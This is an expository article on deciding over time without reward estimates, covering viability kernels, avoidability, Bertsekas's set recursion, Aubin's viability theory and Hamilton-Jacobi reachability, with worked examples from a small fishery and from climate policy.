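# Viable and avoidable states: deciding over time without reward estimates

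## Decision problems in which no reward can be stated

In a sequential decision problem, someone makes several decisions in a row, and each one changes the situation in which the next is made. Examples are setting a yearly fishing quota, driving through traffic, and cutting greenhouse-gas emissions over a century. In the standard treatment, which goes back to the American mathematician Richard Bellman in the 1950s, one assigns a number to the worth of each step and looks for the way of deciding that maximizes the sum. For some problems, nobody has these numbers or people cannot agree on them. Mathematicians, climate researchers and computer scientists have shown that one can still establish from which situations the process can continue, which situations lead to failure whatever anyone does, and which bad futures a decision maker can still avoid.

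### States, actions and transitions

A *state* is all the information about the system that matters for what can happen next. *Sequential Decision Problems, Dependent Types and Generic Solutions* (Botta, Jansson and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from models of international climate agreements, where a state might consist of three numbers: an estimate of the greenhouse-gas concentration, a measure of gross domestic product, and the number of years since some pre-industrial reference date. It is not always obvious what belongs in the state. If decision makers collect data and want to use them later, the state must include those data too.

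An *action* (called a "control" in many control papers) is an option open to the decision maker in a state. In the climate case, it could be a rate of emission cuts or a level of investment. The options usually depend on the state, since nobody can catch more fish than there are. Decision makers also sometimes rule out an option because it could lead to a state they could not manage.

The *transition function* is the rule that connects one state to the next, and it has three forms. In a deterministic problem, a state and an action together determine a single next state. In a non-deterministic problem, they determine a list of possible next states, without probabilities. In a stochastic problem, each state on the list has a probability. The last two forms are needed for problems such as setting a carbon tax, where a government chooses the rate but does not know exactly how far emissions will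 fall in response. The problem is stochastic if the government's advisers can estimate how likely each response is, and non-deterministic if they can only say which responses are possible.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. When the transition function is deterministic and the decision maker knows the starting state exactly, a policy has no advantage over a list of actions, because one can work out every later state in advance. Suppose instead that the first action can lead to either of two states. The actions available in the second year may differ between them, and so may the best choice. Before the first year is over, one can therefore only say what the second action should be for each state that might occur. Botta, Jansson and Ionescu (2017), who introduced the theory of avoidability in *Contributions to a computational theory of policy advice and avoidability*,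 give the example of a driver who turns left, then right, waits ten seconds at the light and turns right again, all without looking, and will probably cause an accident. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) makes the same point in terms of feedback, noting that someone who observes the state before choosing the next action can keep reducing the uncertainty as the process unfolds. Botta and colleagues conclude that scientific advisers owe a government a set of rules, one for each decision step, and should generally not try to provide a fixed plan of action.

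### What the reward function does

States, actions and transitions describe what can happen, but not how good it would be. The standard method adds a *reward function*, which gives a number for the worth of each step, depending on the present state, the action and the next state. Botta and colleagues use an example with five columns, a to e, in which the decision maker moves left, right or straight ahead at every step. Moving from b to c earns a reward of 3, and one run of four moves (right, right, ahead, ahead) earns 16 in total. The task is to find the moves with the largest total reward.

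Backward induction, the usual method of solution, starts from the end. With no steps left, every state has the value 0. With one step left, one picks for each state the action with the best reward. With two steps left, one picks the action with the best sum of immediate reward and value of the state that follows, which the previous round has already supplied, and so on back to the present. In symbols,

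V₀(x) = 0 and Vₙ(x) = maxₐ M[ r(x, a, x′) + Vₙ₋₁(x′) ],

where x is the present state, a an action, x′ a possible next state, r the reward function, and M a way of summing up several possible outcomes in one number, such as their average or the worst of them. Recording the best action for every state at every round yields the optimal policies.

The recipe is general, and it works for all three kinds of transition function. But it cannot start without r. [*](#)

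The tutorial *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs* (2020) lists an objective function as one of the five elements of any sequential decision problem, along with states, decisions, incoming information and transitions. On that view, a problem without a reward function is not yet fully specified. Botta and colleagues call the dependence on rewards the major weakness of their version of the standard theory. They argue that uncertain transitions are not a serious obstacle in climate research, at least in principle, but that in most practical cases it is not obvious how to define the rewards.

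### Why the reward may be missing

Practical, ethical and operational difficulties can prevent a reward from being stated. More specifically, a reward can be missing because nobody knows what the outcomes are worth, because finding out would cost too much, or because people disagree about their worth on ethical grounds. All three reasons apply to cutting greenhouse-gas emissions. The usual approach there is to derive the reward from a cost-benefit analysis that weighs the cost of the cuts against the climate damage avoided.

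The size of the damage from warming is largely unknown. In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, put the cost of about two degrees of warming at 0.2 to 2 percent of income. British officials thought these figures "at best an underestimate, and at worst completely meaningless", according to a Guardian report quoted in Carbon Brief's *Calculating damages*. Eight years later the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* stated that existing estimates vary so widely, and rest on such different methods, that no robust range can be identified. A commentary from the London School of Economics (LSE) welcomed this as a belated admission that the published estimates are unreliable. The IPCC still expressed high confidence that damages generally grow faster than in proportion to warming, and that they will be lower at 1.5 degrees than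 at 3. So researchers can rank the outcomes fairly well but have poor estimates of how much they differ. Backward induction needs more than a ranking, because it adds damages to the costs of preventing them.

Even where research could in principle supply the rewards, estimating them can be too expensive. A reward function needs a value for every combination of state, action and next state. With three state variables at ten levels each, ten actions, and five possible outcomes per action, a single decision step needs 50,000 values. Climate modellers avoid specifying each value separately by using a damage function, a formula that converts warming into lost output, but the formula itself takes work to build. Van der Wijst, Bosello and colleagues (2023) built one from physical models of climate impacts in *New damage curves and multimodel analysis suggest lower optimal temperature*, and ran the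 result through three economic models. Their medium estimates put global damages at 10 to 12 percent of GDP by 2100, and they describe the set of impacts behind this figure as "wide but still incomplete". A town council or a small fishery is unlikely to pay for work on this scale.

More research would not remove the ethical disagreement. To get a single number, an analyst has to convert unlike things into one another at some rate of exchange, which economists call a price. Jansson, Botta and Richter (2025), in *Optimization under uncertainty*, note that nearly all the integrated assessment models used in climate policy advice, which combine a model of the economy with one of the climate, rest on a system of such prices. That system implies how many human lives the Greenland ice sheet is worth. They also observe that keeping only one objective, such as cutting emissions, does not solve the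 problem, because mass starvation would cut emissions too.

*Ethics and Climate Change Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Aldred, 2009) examines the ethical questions raised by the monetary value of a human life, the discounting of future costs and benefits, and the treatment of risk. *Economics, ethics and climate change* (Dietz, Hepburn and Stern, 2009) adds the question of how to weigh rich people against poor people living at the same time.

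Discounting shows how much can depend on one such choice. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, damage worth $1,000 a century from now counts as about $370 today; at 2 percent it counts as $138, and at 3 percent as $52. Experts may disagree about the rate less than is commonly thought. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, surveyed experts and found that more than three-quarters considered 2 percent acceptable, although they disagreed about the procedure and the exact figure. This consensus is real, but it covers only specialists' opinions on one parameter and does not settle the price of a life.

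People can also disagree about how to treat risk. Suppose one climate policy leads to damages of 4 units for certain, while another leads to 1 unit with a probability of 90 percent and to 20 units otherwise. Anyone who goes by the average will choose the second policy (2.9 against 4), and anyone who goes by the worst case will choose the first (4 against 20). Jansson and colleagues conclude that people with identical data can rationally choose contradictory policies. This disagreement concerns M in the formula above, not r, so it would remain even if everyone agreed completely on rewards.

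One response is to keep the objectives separate and show decision makers every option that cannot be improved on one objective without a loss on another. Jansson and colleagues recommend this for many problems. It needs no prices, but it still requires a measure for each objective, and somebody still has to choose among the remaining options.

### Three questions that need no reward

Another response starts from what people want from climate policy. According to Botta and colleagues, they want above all to avoid future states that they consider potentially harmful. This suggests three questions that we can ask without saying how much anything is worth.

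The first question is whether the process can go on. A state is *viable for n steps* if some policy keeps the process going, or keeps it acceptable, for n more steps whatever outcomes occur. The states from which the system can stay acceptable forever make up the viability kernel. The second question is whether a given future state can come about. It is *reachable from* the present state if some choice of actions, with some possible outcomes, leads there. The third is whether one can avoid that state, which means, roughly, that a different and sufficiently viable state is reachable at the same step.

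All three questions can be answered using only states, actions and a transition function, plus a list of acceptable states if the question is about staying within them.

### A fish stock as an example

A very small fishery makes these ideas easier to follow. The stock has a level from 0 to 5. Each year the fishers must harvest at least 1 unit, because they live on the catch, and they can take at most the whole stock. What they leave in the water becomes next year's stock according to this table:

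| Left after the harvest | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year's stock, ordinary year | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Next year's stock, bad year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In an ordinary year, a remainder of 2 or more grows by one unit, and a remainder of 1 stays at 1. In a bad year, nothing grows. A stock of 0 is the failure state. It allows no harvest, so the process ends there.

In an ordinary year that starts with a stock of 3, harvesting 1 unit leaves 2, which grow back to 3. Harvesting 2 leaves 1, which stays at 1. Harvesting all 3 leaves nothing. The states reachable from 3 in one year are therefore 3, 1 and 0. If bad years can occur, 2 is also reachable, because a state is reachable if any possible outcome leads to it.

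Calling stock 0 a failure is a judgement that does not follow from the table. An agency trying to rid a lake of an invasive species would call the same state a success. But this is a weaker judgement than a reward function requires. Marking the failure states means answering six yes-or-no questions, one for each stock level. A full reward function needs 21 mutually comparable numbers, one for each possible combination of stock, harvest and next year's stock. Two people who disagree about how much better a stock of 5 is than a stock of 4 can still agree that 0 is unacceptable.

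Formally, one can write the yes-or-no answers as a very crude reward function. Botta and colleagues suggest a reward of 0 for the states to avoid and 1 for all others, so the total over n steps is n only if the process never enters one of the states to avoid. Backward induction then works as before.

In the fishery the line is easy to draw because the process stops at 0, but the climate has no such obvious place to draw it. The 1992 United Nations climate convention commits its members to preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate system. The IPCC wrote in its Third Assessment Report, and repeated in its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), that science can inform the decision about what counts as dangerous, but that the decision itself is a value judgement reached through social and political processes. The basis for that judgement also varies by region because the consequences of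 warming do, and a level of warming that one country can tolerate may be a failure state for another.

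## Staying inside a set of states: from Nagumo to Aubin, 1942–1994

Once someone has separated the acceptable states from the failure states, whether a system can stay among the acceptable ones is a purely mathematical question. In 1942 the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo answered it for continuously moving systems that nobody controls. Control engineers and mathematicians later extended his answer to systems with a decision maker, and by 1994 a computer could solve small problems of this kind.

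### Nagumo's condition at the boundary

Suppose the state x moves with a velocity that depends only on its position, so that x′ = f(x). A continuous path cannot leave a set without crossing its boundary, so we only need to check the velocity on the boundary to know whether the state can stay inside. *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020), which applies Nagumo's theorem to robots, gives the condition geometrically: the velocity must point into the set or run tangent to it.

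A fishery in continuous time shows how the check works. Let x be the fish stock as a fraction of the largest stock the water can support, and suppose it grows by x(1 − x) per year while the fishers remove 0.16 per year. Then x′ = x(1 − x) − 0.16. If the fishers want to keep the stock between 0.2 and 1, they need to check the two endpoints. At 1 there is no growth, so the stock falls by 0.16 per year, into the permitted range. At 0.2 growth is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which equals the catch, so the stock stays constant. Both points pass, so the stock can stay in the range forever. If the fishers lower the minimum to 0.1, the check fails, because growth there is only 0.09 and the stock falls below the minimum.

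On a line it is obvious which way is inwards, but at the corner of a square, or on a set with a ragged edge, one needs a definition. Georges Bouligand and Francesco Severi had independently supplied one in the early 1930s. A direction v belongs to the *tangent cone* of a set K at the point x if

lim inf d(x + hv, K) / h = 0 as h shrinks to 0,

where d is the distance to K. In words, there are arbitrarily short steps along v that miss the set by an amount that is negligible compared with the length of the step. At a point in the interior, every direction belongs to the tangent cone. On a smooth edge half of the directions do, and at the corner of a square a quarter of them.

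Aubin (1999), in *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, gives the theorem in its modern form. Let K be a closed set, meaning one that contains its boundary, and let f be continuous. Then from every starting point in K at least one path stays in K for some time if and only if f(x) lies in the tangent cone to K at x for every x in K. At least one path stays forever if the speed also grows no faster than in proportion to the distance from the origin. Without a limit on growth, a path could run off to infinity in a finite time while never leaving K. The words "at least one" are needed because a continuous f can allow several paths from the same starting point. Where the path is unique, the theorem settles whether the system stays in K.

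The theorem counts motion along the boundary as staying inside, which leaves no margin for error. If the fishers have overestimated growth at 0.2 even slightly, the stock falls below the floor. *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones* (2025) proves a stricter version with a narrower cone of directions, so the state stays in the set for a while even if the velocity is slightly off.

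Nagumo's result had little immediate influence. According to Aubin, mathematicians apparently forgot it and then rediscovered it many times over the following twenty years.

### Bertsekas's set recursion

Nagumo's theorem does not cover the small fishery from the previous section, because the fishers choose their harvest and the stock changes in yearly steps. A state that changes in steps can jump over the boundary. If the fishers have a stock of 5 and take all of it, the stock is 0 the next year, without passing through the values in between. One therefore has to check every state, not only those on the boundary.

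Dimitri Bertsekas, then a young control engineer at Stanford, found a general way of doing this. At the time, engineers who wanted to keep a system close to some reference point usually penalized every deviation and minimized the total penalty. Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, instead specified a region around the reference point and asked whether any way of deciding could hold the system there for all time. He and others, including Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, had already studied the problem for a finite number of steps. All this work allowed for disturbances that the decision maker cannot predict. Without them, the method is as follows:

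K(0) = the acceptable set,
K(k+1) = all states in K(k) from which some available action leads back into K(k).

The set K(k) contains the states that are viable for k steps, meaning those from which the system can stay acceptable for k more steps.

Here is what can happen in the fishery if every year is an ordinary year:

| Stock | Next year's stock after each possible harvest |
|---|---|
| 1 | harvest 1 → 0 |
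| 2 | harvest 1 → 1; harvest 2 → 0 |
| 3 | harvest 1 → 3; harvest 2 → 1; harvest 3 → 0 |
| 4 | harvest 1 → 4; harvest 2 → 3; harvest 3 → 1; harvest 4 → 0 |
| 5 | harvest 1 → 5; harvest 2 → 4; harvest 3 → 3; harvest 4 → 1; harvest 5 → 0 |

The recursion starts with K(0) = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, since only a stock of 0 counts as failure. In the first round, stock 1 drops out because its only harvest leads to 0. Stock 2 stays because a harvest of 1 leads to stock 1, which is in K(0). So K(1) = {2, 3, 4, 5}. In the second round, stock 2 drops out because stock 1 is no longer in the set, leaving K(2) = {3, 4, 5}. The third round changes nothing, because a harvest of 1 from stock 3 leads back to 3, and stocks 4 and 5 can stay constant in the same way.

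The viability kernel is therefore {3, 4, 5}. Stocks 1 and 2 are acceptable today but will inevitably run out, which can't be seen from the present state alone. With a stock of 2, the fishers can make a living this year, but they must take at least 1 unit. The remaining unit does not grow, and they have to take it the next year.

### Why the recursion stops at the right set

For a system with finitely many states and actions, one must prove that the recursion ends, that one can remain in the set it ends with, and that one cannot remain among the acceptable states indefinitely after starting outside that set.

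The recursion ends because it only removes states. If a round removes nothing, the next round starts from the same set and also removes nothing, so the result is final. Every earlier round removes at least one state, so with N acceptable states, at most N rounds can change anything. The fishery has five acceptable states and needed two such rounds.

Let K* be the final set. Since the last round removed nothing, every state in K* has an action that leads back into K*. By taking such an action each time, the decision maker can stay in K* forever. One action per state is enough, so the policy need not change from year to year. Bertsekas proved the general result that if a policy that varies over time can keep the system in a region, a fixed policy can too.

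Let D be any set of acceptable states in which one can remain, meaning that each state in D has an action leading back into D. All of D is in K(0). If all of D is in K(k), then each state in D has an action leading into D, and hence into K(k), so it is also in K(k+1). By induction, the recursion never removes any state of D. K* is therefore the largest set in which one can remain. It also contains every state from which the system can stay acceptable forever, because the states visited along the way form such a set D.

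The calculation is short if the system is small. Each round requires at most one look-up for each combination of state and action. The fishery has 15 combinations, so the maximum of five rounds and one final check would take at most 90 look-ups.

### Infinitely many actions

With infinitely many actions, the argument can fail. For example, suppose a debtor can postpone bankruptcy to any date but has to name the date now. In the start state, the debtor chooses a whole number n. This leads to a state with exactly n acceptable steps left (counting the arrival as the first), then to one with n − 1 left, and so on until failure. For any k, the debtor can choose n = k, so the start state is in every K(k) and the recursion never removes it. But the debtor cannot stay solvent forever, because any n they choose is finite.

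The recursion eventually removes every other state. After infinitely many rounds, only the start state is left, and all its actions lead to removed states. Bertsekas constructed a system on the number line with the same defect. In one version, no state can be kept in the region forever, although some states remain after every round.

The remedy is to require *compactness*, which for sets of numbers or vectors means that the set is closed and bounded. If every set in a sequence is compact and nonempty, and each lies inside the one before, then at least one element belongs to all of them. This fails for the debtor's choices, because surviving round k requires choosing a number of at least k, and no number is at least as large as every k.

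If the set of actions is compact and the next state depends continuously on the present state and the action, then the decision maker can carry on forever from any state that survives every round. For each k, the actions that lead from such a state into K(k) form a compact, non-empty set, and these sets shrink as k grows, so some action belongs to all of them. That action leads to a state that also survives every round, and the argument repeats. Wang and Zhang (2026), whose main interest is learning the sets from data, use this argument in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* to prove that the recursion converges to the viability kernel, assuming also that the acceptable set is closed. Bertsekas instead required compactness of the combinations of state and action that survive each round. He noted that finite sets always satisfy this condition, and that any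 calculation on a digital computer uses finite sets.

### Aubin's viability theory

From 1976 the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators developed a continuous-time theory for systems that can move in more than one way. Jacques Monod's biology book *Chance and Necessity* inspired the theory. Aubin took chance to mean that a system can move on from a state in several ways, and necessity to mean that it must respect certain constraints to survive.

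Mathematically, this is a *differential inclusion*. An ordinary differential equation assigns one velocity to each state, while a differential inclusion x′ ∈ F(x) assigns a set F(x) of possible velocities. If the state moves with velocity f(x, u) when a decision maker chooses action u, then F(x) consists of the velocities f(x, u) for all actions available in x. In the continuous fishery, if the fishers can choose any catch from 0.16 to 0.30 per year, then at a stock of 0.5, where growth is 0.25, F contains all velocities from −0.05 to +0.09.

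Aubin's *Viability Theory* (1991) extended Nagumo's theorem to such systems. A closed set K is *viable* if, from every starting point in K, at least one path stays in K. This holds if and only if, at every x in K, at least one velocity in F(x) lies in the tangent cone. So the decision maker needs only one safe action at each point.

The usual assumptions are that F(x) is nonempty, compact and convex, that it does not suddenly become larger when x changes slightly (upper semicontinuity), and that speeds grow at most in proportion to the distance from the origin. Convexity means that if two velocities are available, all the averages between them are too. It is required because the proof builds approximate paths out of many short steps and then lets the steps shrink. An approximate path may alternate rapidly between two velocities, and in the limit it moves with their average. If that average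 were not in F(x), the limit would not be a possible path.

The same issue comes up in practice. In *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017) studied a small model of the climate and the economy in which a government could make renewable energy cheaper relative to fossil fuels and choose between normal and low growth. In part of the state space, the support for renewables is too weak to make them competitive, and either growth rate alone would eventually break the limit set on atmospheric carbon or the one on economic output. The system could stay within both limits only by switching quickly between the two rates. Kittel and colleagues accept this switching as a stand-in for an intermediate growth rate, which they left out for simplicity.

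### Viability kernels and capture basins

Often the acceptable set as a whole is not viable, so one looks for what Aubin called its viability kernel. He proved that, for differential equations, this kernel is the largest closed viable subset of the acceptable set. His result is the continuous-time counterpart of Bertsekas's.

In the continuous fishery, suppose any stock from 0.1 to 1 is acceptable. With the smallest permitted catch of 0.16, the stock holds at 0.2 and falls from any level below that. The viability kernel is therefore the range from 0.2 to 1, and stocks from 0.1 to just below 0.2 are doomed. A stock of 0.15 reaches the floor of 0.1 after about one year, a stock of 0.19 after 3.6 years, and a stock of 0.199 after 7.4 years. Near the edge of the kernel, the decline is so slow at first that the fishers might mistake a doomed stock for a stable one.

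Aubin also studied the *capture basin* of a target, which is the set of states from which the system can reach the target in finite time. The version more useful here also requires the system to stay in acceptable states until it gets there. In a finite system, one can compute it by starting with the target and repeatedly adding the acceptable states from which some action leads into the set built so far.

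In the yearly fishery, a stock can be viable without being able to recover. If the target is a stock of 4, a harvest of 2 reaches it from 5. From 3, even the smallest harvest leads only back to 3, so fishing can continue forever but the stock will never return to 4. The capture basin of stock 4 is therefore {4, 5}.

It also matters whether the system has to stay acceptable along the way. If the fishers had savings and could go without a catch for one year, they could let a stock of 2 grow to 3 and then fish forever. The rule that they must take at least 1 unit every year prevents this. A stock of 1 would be lost in either case, since a single unit does not grow.

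Kittel and colleagues note that if the system can remain in the target forever, then every state from which it can reach the target while staying acceptable belongs to the viability kernel. One can therefore show that a state is viable by finding a single acceptable route from it to a place already known to be safe.

### Changing course only when viability requires it

Viability theory usually leaves the decision maker with many permissible actions. Aubin suggested a way to choose among them without a reward, which is to keep the same action until it would take the system out of the kernel. He called the resulting paths "heavy", by analogy with a heavy body that keeps its motion unless forced to change it. *Smooth and Heavy Solutions to Control Problems* (Aubin, 1985) introduced these paths, together with a rule that gives the set of actions available to a viable path at each state.

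Fishers with a stock of 5 who have been taking 2 units a year can continue for two more years, which brings the stock to 4 and then to 3. A third harvest of 2 would lead to the doomed stock of 1, so once the stock reaches 3 they have to switch to taking 1 unit a year.

In the continuous fishery, the same principle lets the fishers keep a catch of 0.24 as the stock falls from 0.3 to 0.2, where they must cut it to 0.16 at once. Real fleets may not be able to cut their catch that abruptly. If the catch can only fall gradually, the present catch affects what can happen next, so it belongs in the state. Some combinations of stock and catch that looked safe are then doomed, because the fishers can't cut the catch in time. The principle is attractive when changing policy is costly or politically difficult, but it uses up the room for manoeuvre because nobody reacts until the system reaches the edge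 of the kernel.

### Saint-Pierre's grid algorithm

A continuous system has infinitely many states, so one cannot check each of them. Saint-Pierre (1994) solved this problem in *Approximation of the viability kernel* by replacing the acceptable set with a grid of points and running a version of the set recursion on it.

Kittel and colleagues describe the steps. One chooses a grid spacing h and a short time step Δt. For each grid point x and each action u, one calculates where the system would be after Δt if the velocity stayed constant, namely at x + f(x, u)Δt. This position will rarely coincide with a grid point. The algorithm therefore counts as possible successors all the grid points within a distance of

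h + ½ M l (Δt)²

of it, where M is the highest speed in the set and l measures how quickly the velocity changes from place to place. The first term allows for the gaps in the grid and the second for the error from treating the velocity as constant. The algorithm then removes every grid point that has no successor left in the set for any action, and repeats this until nothing changes. As h and Δt shrink to zero in the right proportion, the result converges to the viability kernel.

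The tolerance protects viable states from removal, at the price of keeping some doomed ones. One can see the size of this effect in the continuous fishery with a fixed catch of 0.16, where the true kernel begins at 0.2, M is 0.16 and l is 1:

| Grid spacing | Time step (years) | Grid points | Lowest stock the algorithm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 91 | 0.12 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 901 | 0.172 |
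| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 9,001 | 0.1892 |

On the coarsest grid, the algorithm keeps nearly all of the doomed stocks. Even with 9,001 points, it keeps a stock of 0.19, which will reach the floor in less than four years. This kind of error is unsafe for a decision maker who wants to avoid failure. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) makes this objection to grid methods in general, since their guarantees hold only in the limit, and proposes a method whose errors are on the safe side at any grid spacing. The problem is smaller for capture basins because, according to Kittel and colleagues, the grid method approaches them from the inside.

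Later work relaxed some of Saint-Pierre's requirements. Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1995), in *An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Hölderian Case*, proved convergence for systems whose velocities vary less smoothly. Kittel and colleagues dealt with two practical obstacles in their climate model. Economic output has no upper limit, but a grid must have one, so they replaced each variable x by x/(c + x), which always lies between 0 and 1. The constant c determines where the grid is finest. Some parts of the model also moved far faster than others, so they rescaled the speed to be roughly the same everywhere. This does not change the kernel, which depends on the path the system takes and not on its speed.

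The more serious difficulty is the number of grid points. With 100 points per variable, a system with one state variable needs 100 points, one with three needs a million, and one with six needs a trillion. *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* (2013) notes that the computation required by all such methods grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Bellman had called this "the curse of dimensionality" in his work on sequential decisions, and the problem remains even without a reward function.

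A modest improvement in accuracy can require many more grid points. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) reports a grid of about 65.5 million points at a spacing of 0.02 and one of about 157 million at 0.015, so reducing the spacing by a quarter multiplied the number of points by 2.4.

Some systems have a structure that makes a full grid unnecessary. The 2013 work on the Riccati transformation splits certain linear systems into smaller parts, computes a kernel for each, and combines them into a set guaranteed to lie inside the true kernel. Bertsekas had already shown how to calculate an ellipsoid for linear systems in which a simple policy can hold the state, provided the available actions are strong enough. All the states in such a set are safe, but the set may be much smaller than the kernel.

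### The table of viability-preserving actions

The kernel shows where the system can be without being doomed. To act on this, a decision maker needs to know which actions keep it there. An action is *viability-preserving* if it leads to a state in the viability kernel. In the yearly fishery the kernel is {3, 4, 5}, and one can read the answer off the list of possible harvests:

| Stock | Viability-preserving harvests |
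|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 2 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3 |

This calculation doesn't use a reward, so the fishers can draw up the table before anyone has said what a unit of fish is worth.

They can also keep using the same table once somebody supplies a reward, as long as the aim is to maximize it subject to never failing. If the stock starts in the kernel and the fishers always choose from the table, it stays in the kernel and they never fail. Choosing a harvest outside the table even once takes the stock out of the kernel, and failure is then certain whatever they do afterwards. So the policies that never fail are exactly those that follow the table, and the reward affects only which of these is best. Backward induction then takes the maximum over the harvests in the table instead of over all harvests.

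Suppose the fishers start with a stock of 5 and plan for three years. Using the same table, they would choose different plans for different rewards. If they want the largest total catch and prefer fish now to fish later, they take 3 units in the first year and 1 in each of the next two. If they value a steady income, they might take 2, 2 and 1. If they care most about the stock itself, perhaps because tourists come to see the seals that feed on it, they take 1 unit every year and the stock remains at 5.

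The restriction reduces the catch over the three years. The first two plans yield 5 units and leave a viable stock. Fishers who cared only about these three years could take 1, 1 and 5, for a total of 7, and leave nothing.

Bertsekas had noticed this advantage in 1972. He conceded that his approach treats small and large departures from the region as equally bad, which may be undesirable, but it yields a collection of policies from which an engineer can pick one with other good properties. The approach only helps someone who regards failure as unacceptable whatever the gain. If a large enough catch could make up for losing the fishery, the best plan may involve a harvest that is not in the table, and the fishers again need a reward function that includes the value of the fishery itself.

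The table also has no rows for stocks 1 and 2, because no harvest at those levels prevents failure. With a stock of 2, the fishers can take both units now, or one this year and one next year, for a total catch of 2 either way. The second plan delays failure by a year, but whether the delay is worthwhile again depends on rewards.

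## Guarantees when outcomes are uncertain, 1971–2010

We found the fishery's viability kernel, {3, 4, 5}, by assuming that every year is ordinary. If bad years can occur, a harvest of 1 from a stock of 3 may leave the stock at 3 or reduce it to 2, and the fishers must choose the harvest before they know which. "The stock can be kept acceptable" can then mean either that some policy works whatever outcomes occur, or that some policy works with a high enough probability.

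### Planning for the worst outcome

Around 1970, engineers usually described disturbances with probabilities. Bertsekas and Rhodes assumed only that each disturbance lies in a known set, and looked for a decision rule that succeeds under the worst combination of disturbances. This approach suits engineers who know the range of the disturbances but not their probabilities, or who must meet a tolerance with certainty. Bertsekas and Rhodes give chemical plants and spacecraft re-entry as examples.

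They treated nature as an opponent. The controller and nature take turns, each knowing all earlier moves, and nature tries to drive the state out of the acceptable set. This changes the set recursion in one respect, since an action must now work for every outcome:

K(k+1) = all states in K(k) from which some available action leads into K(k) whatever outcome occurs.

In each round, Bertsekas and Rhodes first shrank the set to allow for the disturbances, then collected the states from which some action reaches the smaller set. For example, if a room must stay between 18 and 22 degrees and the weather can shift its temperature by up to half a degree an hour in either direction, the controller has to aim for a temperature between 18.5 and 21.5. The recursion removes only states from which the disturbances can cause a failure whatever the controller does.

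In a bad year the fish do not grow, so even the smallest harvest lowers the stock by 1. The recursion removes one state per round:

| Years to survive | Stocks from which survival is certain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 4, 5 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 5 | none |

With a stock of x, the fishers can be sure of exactly x − 1 years. The worst-case viability kernel is empty, but the kernel for ordinary years contains three of the five acceptable stocks.

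Bertsekas allowed for this possibility in *Infinite Time Reachability*. He showed that a controller can keep the state in a region forever from at least one starting point if and only if the region contains a smaller set where the controller can keep the state forever from every starting point in that set. The fishery has no such set, so no controller can keep it in the region forever from any starting point.

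All this assumes that the controller knows the current state. Bertsekas and Rhodes found only sufficient conditions for controllers with inexact measurements, so such a controller may be able to succeed even when those conditions are not met.

### Aubin's treatment of chance

Aubin also described uncertainty without probabilities. If a decision maker chooses the velocity in a differential inclusion, the relevant set is the viability kernel, which contains the states from which at least one path stays acceptable. If chance determines the velocity, the relevant set is the *invariance kernel*, which contains the states from which every path stays acceptable.

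The difference matters even in ordinary years, when the viability kernel is {3, 4, 5}. If nobody regulates the fleet, an observer cannot predict its harvest either. The invariance kernel is then empty, because the fleet may take the whole stock in the first year.

Aubin called this kind of uncertainty "tychastic", after the Greek word for chance, and compared the approach to insurance. The approach is to work out what it takes to be safe from all the bad outcomes, without estimating how likely they are. In the fishery, a guarantee of n years requires a stock of n + 1, so the largest possible stock guarantees four years.

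### A value function whose sign marks the safe states

In continuous time, one has to calculate how a whole set of states changes shape, which is difficult. The American mathematician Rufus Isaacs had studied a similar problem in pursuit and evasion, where one player tries to catch another. *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) built on his work. Its approach, called *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, replaces the set with a function that is easier to compute.

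One starts with a function g that is positive in acceptable states and zero or negative in failure states. For two aircraft that must stay more than five nautical miles apart, g could be their distance minus five. The controller tries to keep the lowest value of g along the path as high as possible, while nature tries to push it down. Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026), in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, write the result as

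S(x) = inf over γ, sup over a, min over s of g(x(s)),

where x is the starting state, x(s) the state at time s, a the controller's actions over the whole period, and γ nature's strategy for reacting to them. "Inf" and "sup" are the minimum and maximum, or the limits where no exact minimum or maximum exists. If S(x) is positive, the controller can avoid failure throughout the period. If it is zero or negative, nature can force a failure.

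For a system that changes in steps, one can calculate the function by backward induction:

S₀(x) = g(x) and Sₙ(x) = min{ g(x), maxₐ minₓ′ Sₙ₋₁(x′) }.

In the fishery, let g be the stock itself. Then Sₙ(x) is the highest level that the fishers can guarantee the stock won't fall below over n years. It equals x − n until it reaches 0. From a stock of 5, they can guarantee 3 after two years and 0 after five, as in the table above.

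The function S resembles the value function of the standard theory, but it does not require anyone to say what a state is worth. Whether a state is safe depends only on the sign of S. If the fishers use the square of the stock for g, the numbers change but the same states are safe. The calculation also does not add anything up over time, so a large stock in one year cannot compensate for an empty sea in another.

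In continuous time, Mitchell and colleagues obtain S by solving a differential equation backwards from the end of the period, where S equals g:

∂S/∂t + min{0, H(x, ∇S)} = 0, with H(x, p) = maxₐ min_b p · f(x, a, b).

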